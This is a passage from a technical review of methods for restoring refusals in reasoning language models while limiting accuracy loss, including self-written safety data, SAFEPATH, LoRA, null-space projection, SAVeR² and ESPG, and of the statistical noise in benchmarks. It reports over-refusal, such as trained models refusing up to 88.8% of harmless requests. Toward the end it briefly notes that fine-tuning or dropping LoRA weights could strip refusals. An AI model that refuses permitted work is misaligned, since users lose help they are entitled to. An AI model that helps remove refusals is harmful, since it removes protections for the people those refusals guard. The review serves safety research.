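Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average with ThinkSafe and fell by 1.9 with SafeChain. ThinkSafe also improved safety more and caused little over-refusal, with models refusing between 0.4% and 6.4% of harmless XSTest requests. The accuracy gains may be inflated, though. Every kind of safety data in the study raised Qwen3-8B's GPQA score by 7 to 11 points, so its original score was probably too low for some reason unrelated to reasoning. The safety gains were modest on the smaller DeepSeek models, and R1-1.5B still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

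In the best test of the hypothesis in any of these studies, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-1.5B each generate a safety dataset with the ThinkSafe instruction, then trained each model on the other's data. Both lost reasoning accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point when trained on its own data. The two models are about the same size, so a size difference can't explain the loss. Qwen3-1.7B fell to about 42%, well below R1-1.5B's own 53.8%, so it did not simply drop to the level of the weaker model that wrote its data. Repeating the exchange with Qwen3-8B and R1-7B also lowered both models' accuracy.

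Unfamiliar text can't fully explain the damage, though. Qwen3-1.7B lost only 3.9 points after training on SafeChain, which contains a much larger DeepSeek model's responses to the same requests. The quality of R1-1.5B's text, or some detail of its format, may have added to the damage.

Models trained on safety data in their own words can still lose accuracy if the data omits their reasoning. When Lee and colleagues deleted the traces from the models' own refusals and left the harmless answers intact, Qwen3-4B's accuracy dropped from 77.2% to 57.8%. Accuracy fell by about 3.5 points for R1-8B and 2 points for Qwen3-0.6B. A reasoning model would rarely write a refusal without a trace, so this result is compatible with the hypothesis. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the model's usual behavior.

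ThinkSafe's training responses gradually become less like what the model would write, because the model changes during training while the dataset stays fixed. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring responses that the current model writes. On Qwen3-0.6B, it reached 45.7% reasoning accuracy, slightly above the original model's 45.0% and ThinkSafe's 44.0%. However, it left the model less safe than ThinkSafe did, and it took 21.3 hours, compared with about 3 for ThinkSafe. Adding a penalty to keep the model's predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's raised ThinkSafe's accuracy to 45.5%. This added less than half an hour.

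### Does it matter who wrote the data?

If familiarity protects a model, text from its teacher should also be fairly safe to train on. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) relied on this idea in *RealSafe-R1*. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to respond to harmful requests and to refuse clearly whenever it noticed an obvious risk. They kept 15,000 refusals with their reasoning traces and used them to train five smaller models. DeepSeek had already trained these models on R1's output, so the style should be familiar even though the models didn't write the refusals themselves.

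Accuracy hardly changed. The average score across MATH500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and the code benchmark LiveCodeBench fell by between 0.8 and 1.9 points for four of the models and rose by 1.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. The averages in the paper look slightly better because they include scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, which rose by 3 to 8 points. LiveCodeBench scores fell for all five models, by 2.2 points on average, so there may be a small real loss in coding accuracy.

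The models kept their accuracy in mathematics and science but became much too cautious. The 7B version refused 88.8% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 8.4%, and the 32B version refused 18.8%, up from 4.8%. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the lack of harmless examples in their data may be responsible.

The loss may have been small because the training was light, rather than because the model was familiar with the writer of the data. Training lasted one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in the DGR experiments. At what appears to be the same low rate, the three DeepSeek models in Zhang, Loye and colleagues' experiments lost no more with data from GPT-4o, a less familiar writer (0.5 points on average), than with data from their teacher, DeepSeek-R1 (0.6 points).

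Results with STAR-1 support the same conclusion. DeepSeek's models lost more accuracy from it than Qwen3 models did, even though DeepSeek-R1 wrote its traces. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the average loss was 1.9 points for the three DeepSeek models and 0.1 for the four Qwen3 models, or 1.0 without the 8B model, whose GPQA score is suspicious. Qwen3-1.7B lost nothing, although STAR-1's perplexity for that model was almost five times that of the model's own data. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek models lost less than the Qwen3 models, 1.2 points on average compared with 2.2. In ordinary use, then, who wrote the data seems to be a poor predictor of the loss.

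### What the opening words tell the model to do

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, tried a much smaller intervention. They trained models to begin their traces on harmful requests with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". The training covered only these eight tokens, and the model continued in its own way. They trained R1-7B on 400 harmful requests alone. For R1-8B, they used 40 harmful requests and, to help preserve its reasoning, 40 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

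The researchers also tried two other openings on R1-8B with the same training settings. All figures in the table are percentages. MBPP tests code, and the harmful score is from BeaverTails.

| Model and training | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | MBPP | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, none | 94.8 | 54.6 | 46.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| R1-7B, DirectRefusal | 85.0 | 38.9 | 26.7 | 50.2 | 32.1 |
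| R1-7B, SafeChain | 92.6 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| R1-7B, SAFEPATH | 94.4 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 12.7 |
| R1-8B, none | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| R1-8B, DirectRefusal | 86.6 | 41.4 | 36.7 | 42.4 | 16.5 |
| R1-8B, SafeChain | 86.2 | 43.4 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 34.0 |
| R1-8B, SAFEPATH | 84.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 7.7 |
| R1-8B, "I think it's a harmful request" | 47.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | – | 2.7 |
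| R1-8B, "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 75.8 | 42.9 | 36.7 | – | 2.0 |

SAFEPATH lowered the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points on R1-7B and 1.7 on R1-8B, while DirectRefusal lowered it by 10.6 and 6.1. The comparison is biased toward SAFEPATH because the models trained for 10,000 steps on DirectRefusal and SafeChain but for 100 or 20 steps with SAFEPATH. Code scores changed little with any method. SAFEPATH's one clear loss was on MATH500, where R1-8B solved 32 fewer of the 500 problems, a larger drop than with DirectRefusal or SafeChain.

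The three openings help test the hypothesis. All are short sentences that the researchers chose, so none is in the model's own words, and the training was the same. MATH500 accuracy fell by 6 points with one opening and by 43 with another, so the sentence's meaning must matter a great deal. Even with SAFEPATH, the safety sentence spread to harmless questions, and R1-8B wrote it an average of 0.22 times per MATH500 problem. After "Let's think about safety first", the model can go on to solve the problem. In a sample problem about exchanging money, both of the other openings led the model to stop and decline. DirectRefusal's fixed sentence closely resembles those two openings, which may be a large part of why it lowers accuracy so much.

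Jeung and colleagues also inserted the safety sentence at the start of every trace without training the model. R1-8B's MATH500 accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.6%, though its GPQA score rose by 8 points. At least some of SAFEPATH's loss on MATH500 may therefore come from the sentence itself rather than the training.

It is less certain that SAFEPATH improves safety than that it preserves accuracy. When Lee and colleagues applied it to seven models with LoRA, the models stayed about as accurate, but the harmful score on HarmBench changed by less than 5 points for every model. On StrongReject, R1-7B's harmful score went from 49.2% to 10.4% in the original study and from 63.6% to 64.9% in Lee and colleagues' study. In a separate run, they trained Qwen3-8B with SAFEPATH on as many requests as ThinkSafe uses. Accuracy was about the same with both methods, but the harmful score was 21.8% with SAFEPATH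 and 9.1% with ThinkSafe.

### The loss that remains

Even with rewritten safety data, s1.1-7B was 9.1 points below its original accuracy with DirectRefusal, 13.7 with STAR-1 and 15.5 with R1-ACT. s1.1-32B was still 8.3 points below its original accuracy. The paraphrased text may still not closely match what these models would write unprompted, and the originals that were kept may also do some harm, but the training settings are probably a larger factor.

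The clearest case is STAR-1, which Wang, Tu and colleagues used for full fine-tuning of five DeepSeek models at a fifth of Xie and colleagues' learning rate. Average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. The largest loss was 3.0 points, on the 7B model, and the 32B model gained 1.3. Likewise, *R1-ACT* (2025) reports that its dataset preserved reasoning in four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, whereas s1.1-7B lost 36.7 points after training on the same data. The models and benchmarks also differed between studies, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. Still, the two studies' results for STAR-1 differ by 16 points, nearly five times what rewriting recovered.

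ThinkSafe causes almost no loss of reasoning accuracy, but Lee and colleagues trained only with LoRA. They note that full fine-tuning may give different results, and no study covered in this report has tried full fine-tuning on refusals that a model wrote from scratch.

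## Does limiting the weight change of safety training avoid the loss?

In most tests so far, limiting the weight change avoids nearly all of the loss. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three DeepSeek reasoning models on DirectRefusal. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their accuracy close to its original level. Other methods remove the part of a safety update that would harm reasoning, or pull the weights back toward their starting values. These changed average accuracy by less than 2 points, though some of the averages include a larger drop on one benchmark. The studies measured refusals right after safety training, not after later harmful fine-tuning.

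### What LoRA limits

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where r is the rank. Training changes only these two matrices, and the constant α scales the update.

Most of the weights in each layer of a language model are in the MLP, the part that processes each token separately. In R1-7B, each MLP contains three matrices of 3,584 by 18,944. Full fine-tuning can change all 67.9 million weights in each matrix. Rank-1 LoRA instead trains 3,584 + 18,944 = 22,528 numbers per matrix, about 3,000 times fewer.

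Limiting the rank of the update still lets training change every weight in the matrix by any amount. But a rank-1 update can only add one fixed vector to the layer's output, in proportion to one feature of the layer's input. This may be enough for refusing, since earlier research found that one or a few directions in a model's internal states largely control whether it refuses.

Full fine-tuning spreads its changes across many more directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths of an update's directions divided by the largest squared strength. An update with 50 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 50. When they fully fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-14B) on refusals, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. They conjecture that most of these changes don't help the model refuse and only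 disturb the weights it needs for reasoning.

### LoRA on three reasoning models

To test the conjecture, they trained R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B on DirectRefusal, once with full fine-tuning for 5 epochs and once with rank-1 LoRA in the MLPs for 10 epochs. After every epoch, they tested the models on AIME 2024, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP, as well as HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which check the code more thoroughly. The models made eight attempts at each problem and could write up to 32,768 tokens, enough for long thinking traces.

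They also corrected a flaw in the code tests. The standard software starts every answer with a sentence that introduces a Python script, so a reasoning model skips its thinking and writes code immediately. They suspect this sentence caused the strangely low HumanEval scores that Jiang and colleagues measured before SafeChain training.

Full fine-tuning made all three models safer and less accurate. LoRA made them similarly safe, on both StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, with little loss of accuracy. R1-7B improved slightly on the reasoning benchmarks, while R1-14B did a little worse than before on code and AIME, and R1-8B did a little worse on AIME. The paper graphs these results without listing the scores, so the size of the remaining loss is uncertain.

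The low rank may not be the only reason LoRA preserved accuracy. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same as in *Safety Tax* and ten times what Zhang, Loye and colleagues recommend. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning to change a model by the same amount, so using the same rate for both probably also made the LoRA runs change the model less. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have preserved much of the accuracy too, but the study does not report such a run.

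LoRA does not protect accuracy with every dataset and setting. In the SafeReAct experiments, training on SafeChain with rank-16 LoRA still lowered accuracy by 15 points on average. SafeChain's long, varied traces give a model far more to learn than a fixed sentence and a refusal, so they may require a more complicated weight update. Where LoRA does protect accuracy, it may partly explain Lee and colleagues' success with self-written refusals.

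### The smallest update that works

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the LoRA settings on R1-14B. For each setting, they kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint from the same run beat on both safety and accuracy, and compared these checkpoints across settings.

Rank-1 LoRA gave the best trade-off on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Adding LoRA to the attention layers made little difference. Of the three projections in each MLP (gate, up and down), training only the up projection worked about as well as training all three, or better on the code benchmarks. Training only the gate or only the down projection was worse.

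The choice of layers to adapt also mattered. R1-14B has 48 layers, and the researchers tried adapting only 16 at a time. Adapting layers 17 to 32 worked as well as adapting all 48 on AIME and GPQA and slightly worse on code, while adapting earlier or later layers gave a clearly worse trade-off. With rank 1 in the up projections of those 16 middle layers, training adjusts only about 300,000 parameters in a model with more than 14 billion.

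These comparisons are less precise than they look. The best checkpoints were picked by their scores on the same benchmarks that the study reports, which favors lucky results, especially on AIME. The constant α also seems to have stayed at 16 throughout, so higher-rank runs had a smaller factor α/r than rank-1 runs, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

### Why spare rank could harm reasoning

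The paper explains the benefit of a low rank with a simplified model in which each task is a linear map from inputs to outputs. The weights start perfect for a base task, which stands for reasoning, and are then trained on a second task, which stands for refusing. The two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions, but the safety inputs also contain a little noise in the reasoning directions.

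The reasoning weights turn this noise into small errors on the safety task. Training can reduce those errors by deleting reasoning weights, and the safety data does not penalize this. Full fine-tuning has no limit on the rank of its weight change, so it eventually deletes all the reasoning weights. LoRA limits the rank, and training uses it to learn the safety task first. Training then uses any remaining rank to delete reasoning weights, starting with the strongest directions.

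If refusing needs rank r_s and LoRA has rank r, the resulting error on the reasoning task is at most about

$$C\,\frac{r-r_s}{D}$$

where D is the stable rank of the reasoning weights and C is the error of a model that has lost the ability completely. With D = 100 and three ranks to spare, the error is at most 3% of C. With D = 5, it could be 60%. A rank that is too low has its own cost, because the model then cannot learn to refuse properly.

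LoRA should therefore work best when the new behavior is simple and the ability to be protected is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume that reasoning is complex but do not measure it. As a check, they gave the chat model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct safety training and tested it on three short language-understanding tasks. LoRA did not offer a good trade-off between safety and accuracy for this model, which fits the prediction. But the model was also much smaller than the others and was evaluated on different tasks, so the result has other possible explanations.

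The simplified model also overestimates the damage from full fine-tuning. It predicts complete forgetting, but s1.1-32B kept about half its accuracy after DirectRefusal. Real training stops long before the end point the theory describes.

### Projecting away from general ability

A low rank limits how many directions an update can use, but not which ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to control both. They took a finished LoRA update for R1-14B and removed the parts along the 64 strongest directions of each original weight matrix. This made the model less safe, so they enlarged what remained by up to 25%. The best version beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA and slightly on MBPP+, but did slightly worse on HumanEval+.

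Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a projection into the training itself. Their method, NSPO, keeps a model's response to ordinary tasks fixed while the model learns safety. GuardSpace does the reverse, keeping the response to harmful prompts fixed while the model learns a task.

The researchers ran 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and code through the model and recorded the inputs K that each layer received. They then built a projection matrix P that keeps only directions these inputs do not use, so that PK = 0. During reinforcement learning for safety, they multiply each layer's gradient G by P before changing the weights:

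$$(W-\eta GP)K = WK - \eta G(PK) = WK$$

The layer's output for the recorded inputs stays the same, so the next layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the model. If PK were exactly zero, the model's predictions on the recorded texts would not change, even with large steps.

In practice, PK is only approximately zero, because the recorded texts contain far more tokens than a layer's input has dimensions and so use almost every direction at least slightly. NSPO treats a direction as free if the recorded inputs use it very little. Texts unlike the 1,000 examples may use the free directions heavily, and the method provides no guarantee for those texts.

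Niu and colleagues tested two chat models. The table compares NSPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, here using safety labels. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench | Harmful score on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, original | 75.4 | 27.6 | 13.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 62.6 | 22.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
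| Llama3-8B-Instruct, NSPO | 76.4 | 27.1 | 13.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, original | 81.7 | 74.8 | 24.1 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO | 80.7 | 74.3 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO | 82.0 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

NSPO made both models safer with almost no loss in mathematics or code. Its largest loss was 2.9 points, for Llama3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval's general instructions. The same kind of reinforcement learning without the projection made the models safe but clearly less capable. Adding the usual penalty for departing from the original model's predictions preserved their abilities but left them much less safe.

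The projection also reduces safety. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of recorded examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their general ability but became less safe, because fewer directions remained free. This could be a serious problem for reasoning models. In a 7B model, a single thinking trace of 5,000 tokens gives a layer more inputs than the layer has dimensions, so protecting many such traces might leave little room to learn refusals. NSPO's tests included no reasoning models, and training used a maximum length of 512 tokens. Both chat models tested also refused most harmful requests before training, so they had less to learn than a model like s1.1-32B, which answered 60% of them harmfully.

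### Projecting only when the gradients conflict

SAVeR², the reinforcement-learning method from Sun and colleagues, was tested on reasoning models and removes much less of the safety update. At each training step, it computes a safety gradient g_s and a reasoning gradient g_r. If their inner product is zero or positive, the safety gradient stays as it is. If the inner product is negative, the two gradients conflict, and SAVeR² adds just enough of the reasoning gradient to cancel the conflict:

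$$\tilde g_s = g_s + c\,g_r, \qquad c = \frac{|\langle g_s, g_r\rangle|}{\|g_r\|^2}$$

For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), the inner product is −1, so c = 1 and the corrected gradient is (0, 2). The correction removes the part of g_s that opposed reasoning and leaves the rest unchanged. It is the smallest change to g_s that removes the conflict.

The full step moves the weights from θ to θ − η(g̃_s + βg_r), where η is the learning rate and β sets the weight of the reasoning data. For a small step, the reasoning loss L_r changes by approximately

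$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta\,\langle g_r,\tilde g_s\rangle-\eta\beta\,\|g_r\|^2$$

After the correction, the inner product is never negative, so neither term can raise the reasoning loss. This is the first-order guarantee. It holds only approximately because the gradient describes the loss at the current weights, and the loss may curve upward along the way. If M is the largest curvature, the total increase over training is at most

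$$\frac{M}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\,\|\tilde g_{s,t}+\beta g_{r,t}\|^2$$

Doubling the learning rate quadruples every term in this sum for the same gradients, so the guarantee is weak for large steps. Nobody knows M for a large language model, so nobody can convert the bound into benchmark points. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, but optimizers such as AdamW rescale the step for each weight, which can bring back a conflict that the projection removed.

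The guarantee also does not extend to tasks outside the reasoning data. The gradient g_r comes from a small batch of problems, and a step that doesn't harm performance on that batch can still harm it on other problems. Sun and colleagues select the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the projection removes less of that gradient. This adds to the risk because the problems that safety training is most likely to harm then have the least influence on g_r.

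The table shows average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, MATH500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU. The comparison method, GRPO, is ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe responses. The last column gives the average score on several safety tests, and higher scores are safer.

| Model | Original | GRPO | SAVeR² | Safety, original → SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
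| R1-7B | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| R1-14B | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 65.8 → 94.3 |

On average, the models lost almost no accuracy and became much safer. But Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they say the safety tax is effectively eliminated, because R1-7B still lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench and R1-14B lost 3.1 points on MMLU. Removing the projection lowered R1-7B's accuracy in mathematics and code by only 1 to 3 points, so the method's other parts (the reward design, the choice of training data and the added reasoning problems) may account for much of the difference from GRPO.

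The version of R1-7B in the table also refused too much. On three sets of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, it refused 47.7% on average, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding harmless requests to the training data lowered the rate to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. The paper's main accuracy results appear to come from the version trained without those requests, because the safety scores match.

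Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its score rose from 38.0% to 73.0% on a test of whether a model's thinking correctly identifies the risk in a request, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The main results for this model don't include mathematics or code tests.

### Freezing the weights that matter for reasoning

A simpler approach is to decide before training which weights may not change. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* briefly describes RPSA, which freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. It finds them with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix F. For a single weight θ_i, the diagonal entry is

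$$F_{ii}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where x is a prompt and y is an answer the model itself writes. A large value means that a small change in the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions. If safety training changes the weights by a small amount δ, the predictions shift by a KL divergence of approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

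*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses the same approximation for the opposite problem, to analyze how fine-tuning on a task damages safety.

Using only the diagonal makes the calculation feasible for billions of weights, but it ignores interactions between them. Suppose two weights each have a diagonal entry of 1 and the entry linking them is 0.9. Changing both by a small amount ε shifts the predictions by 1.9ε², almost twice the ε² estimated from the diagonal alone. Weights that look unimportant individually can therefore matter a great deal together, and RPSA would leave them free to change. Freezing could also make refusals harder to learn if reasoning and refusal share weights, as the neuron experiments by Yan and colleagues suggest.

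RPSA is the least certain of these methods. Its description supports the idea of limiting weight change but does not show that the method works, because it gives no accuracy or safety figures and does not name the models.

### Pulling the weights back

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, limited the size of the change instead of its direction. Their method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies, a form of training that needs no gradients. At each step, they make 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. Another language model scores the copies' responses, and the training program combines the random changes into an update ĝ that favors those with higher scores. The update rule also includes an anchor:

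$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\hat g_t-\alpha\lambda(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

Here α is the learning rate (not LoRA's scaling constant), θ₀ is the original model's weights, and λ sets the strength of the pull back toward them. If the update ĝ stayed constant, the weights would settle ĝ/λ away from θ₀. With λ = 10, as in the experiments, that distance is a tenth of the update's length.

The training data were only 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. During training, the model received a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. This made safe responses more common, so there were safe responses to reward. The researchers removed the prompt for the final test because people who download an open model may not use one.

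The test used VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. The unsafe rate is the share of complete responses, including the thinking trace, that gave harmful help. Accuracy is measured on 200 MATH problems.

| Training | Unsafe rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG solved one fewer problem than the original model. The version without the anchor solved only two fewer problems than ESPG but was clearly less safe, so the anchor seems to have helped safety more than accuracy. Latif and colleagues suggest that staying near the original weights may preserve internal features the model uses to refuse, but they did not test this.

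The comparison with GRPO is less informative because GRPO used 1,000 training requests and generated 19,200 responses, while ESPG used 30 requests and generated 90,000 responses. We therefore cannot attribute GRPO's ten lost problems to its lack of an anchor.

The experiment is also small in other ways, with one model, one training run per method, and no test of science or code. The model already solves 93% of the MATH problems, so a loss on harder problems could go unnoticed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses both during training and in the main safety test, so ESPG may have learned that judge's preferences. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they checked earlier versions on the same test requests and still need to measure over-refusal. They have not yet compared ESPG with LoRA.

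### Restored refusals and lasting refusals

Safety training restores refusals if the model declines harmful requests when the training ends. The refusals last only if they also survive later fine-tuning, a property Rosati and colleagues call resistance. Restored refusals may be enough for a company that controls all further training, but a developer who publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model needs refusals that last.

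None of the main experiments on LoRA, NSPO, SAVeR² and ESPG retested the finished models after fine-tuning them on harmful data or on a customer's harmless data. The available description of RPSA does not mention such a test either. Some of these studies used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. With SAVeR², R1-7B gave safe responses to at least 99% of the StrongREJECT requests, whether plain or disguised. But a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so this result is little evidence that the model would stay safe if an attacker trained it.

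Fine-tuning can probably also weaken restored refusals in reasoning models. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning attacks undermined the safety training of models that write out their reasoning. Cao and colleagues also found in their experiments that harmless fine-tuning can weaken even the refusals that come from a developer's full safety training.

A small safety update might be especially easy to reverse. If changing one direction per matrix is enough to restore refusals, an attacker may need to change only one per matrix to remove them. When a developer publishes the LoRA matrices as a separate file, a user can leave them out. Merging them into the weights prevents this, but further training can still cancel their effect. Full fine-tuning changes many more directions, but most of those changes may have nothing to do with refusing, so they may not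 make the refusals harder to remove.

Researchers could settle much of this by training two copies of R1-7B on refusals, one with rank-1 LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, until both had the same harmful score. They could then fine-tune both copies on the same worked mathematics, with and without some harmful examples, and measure the harmful score and reasoning accuracy again. If the LoRA copy lost its refusals sooner, its higher accuracy would have come with less durable refusals. A developer might then have to repeat the safety training after every customer's job, and even a small loss of accuracy each time could add up.

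## How much of the measured loss is lost reasoning ability?

No study has directly measured how much of the loss is lost reasoning ability. Chance can't explain the largest losses, such as the 42.8 points that s1.1-32B lost on MATH500 after training on DirectRefusal. But those losses probably come partly from answers that the scoring program could not read, refusals of harmless questions, and problems that the model answered without its usual thinking. Losses of a few points on one benchmark could often be due to chance.

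### Five reasons for a missed problem

A defended model may miss a problem that it solved before for any of the reasons in the table.

| Reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the test and compare the two models problem by problem |
| Cut-off trace | Count the responses that reach the token limit, then raise the limit |
| Unreadable answer | Have a person or another model regrade the responses marked wrong |
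| Refusal | Search the responses for refusals |
| Wrong reasoning | Read the finished, readable attempts that are still wrong |

Only wrong reasoning is clearly a loss of reasoning ability. A refusal leaves the user no better off than a wrong answer does, but the developer would need a different remedy for it.

Apart from chance, accuracy is the product of four shares:

$$A = f \cdot a \cdot v \cdot c$$

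In an invented example, 98% of a model's responses finish within the token limit before safety training, all of those attempt an answer, the scoring program can read 98% of the attempts, and 95% of the readable answers are correct. Accuracy is the product of these four shares, or 91%. After training, the shares are 95%, 60%, 95% and 90%, and accuracy is 49%. Accuracy has fallen by 42 points, about as much as s1.1-32B lost on MATH500, but the share of readable answers that are correct has fallen by only 5 points. Huang and colleagues don't report any of the four shares for their models, or the token limit they used.

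### What chance can explain

An accuracy p measured on n problems has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The original s1.1-32B scored 40.00% on AIME 2024, or 12 of 30 problems, so its standard error is 8.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On GPQA Diamond, the standard errors before and after training on SafeChain are 3.5 and 3.6 points, which combine to 5.0. The loss was 7.1 points, or 1.4 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

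The table applies the same calculation to all of the s1.1-32B results from *Safety Tax*. SE stands for standard errors.

| Benchmark | Loss with DirectRefusal | Loss with SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 points (2.4 SE) | 10.0 points (0.8 SE) |
| GPQA Diamond | 23.2 points (4.8 SE) | 7.1 points (1.4 SE) |
| MATH500 | 42.8 points (16.7 SE) | 4.2 points (2.2 SE) |

DirectRefusal's losses on GPQA Diamond and MATH500 are far larger than chance would likely produce. SafeChain's losses are less certain, and its largest loss in points, on AIME, is the weakest evidence. Across all three benchmarks, however, the model trained with SafeChain gave 38 fewer correct answers out of 728, a drop of about 2.7 standard errors. SafeChain therefore probably lowered the model's accuracy, but the average loss of 7.09 points is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 4.5 points.

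This calculation is probably too cautious, because it treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question instead. If b problems were solved only before training and c only after, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

SafeChain's loss on GPQA Diamond means that the model stopped solving 14 more problems than it started solving (b − c = 14). If it stopped solving 20 and started solving 6, the standard error is 2.5 points and the loss is convincing. If it stopped solving 50 and started solving 36, the standard error is 4.7 points and the loss could easily be chance. The published totals are the same in both cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly notes that a 10-point gap on an exam is stronger evidence if both models took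 exactly the same exam.

Repeated runs also help, since reasoning models usually sample their answers at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 random seeds for each of nine models, with the most variation on small tests such as AIME. It recommends at least ten runs on a test of that size. Scores on MATH500 vary much less, and R1-7B's had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points over three runs. GPQA Diamond falls in between. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), R1-7B scored 51.0% on it with one seed and 58.6% with another, a slightly larger gap than SafeChain's loss on s1.1-32B.

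These standard errors leave out variation due to the computer used and to chance in training. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that R1-7B's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 6 points between computing clusters. When Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with three seeds, the resulting models' rates of harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Accuracy may vary less between seeds, but a study that trains one model per dataset cannot measure that variation.

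### Which way a token limit biases the loss

A model that reaches the token limit while still thinking has usually not given an answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced accuracy and that responses close to a limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. Many safety studies allow far fewer tokens. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, for example, allowed 5,000 for the thinking and the answer together.

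A limit can make the safety tax look smaller or larger than it is. Let A₀ and A₁ be the model's accuracy before and after safety training with unlimited tokens, and let k₀ and k₁ be the shares of its correct solutions that the limit cuts off. Then

$$\text{measured tax} = (A_0 - A_1) - (A_0k_0 - A_1k_1)$$

Suppose safety training lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% when traces have no length limit. If the training also shortens the traces, a limit might cut off 20% of the correct solutions before training but only 5% after it. Measured accuracy would then rise from 64% to 66.5%, hiding the 10-point loss. If the training instead lengthens the traces, and the limit cuts off 5% of the correct solutions before training and 20% after it, measured accuracy would fall from 76% to 56%, twice the actual loss.

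DirectRefusal trains models to write very short reasoning traces, so a tight length limit would most likely hide some of the damage it does. When a model falls into a loop and repeats itself until the limit, the cut-off is a symptom of damage, and raising the limit would not help. The 3B model trained with the Safety-Direction Penalty often did this on harmful requests.

In the study with the 5,000-token limit, the undefended s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model it was fine-tuned from. Reasoning training is unlikely to have halved the model's knowledge, especially since s1.1-7B scored much higher than the chat model on GPQA Diamond (39.9% against 23.7%). It is more likely that the test penalized long traces.

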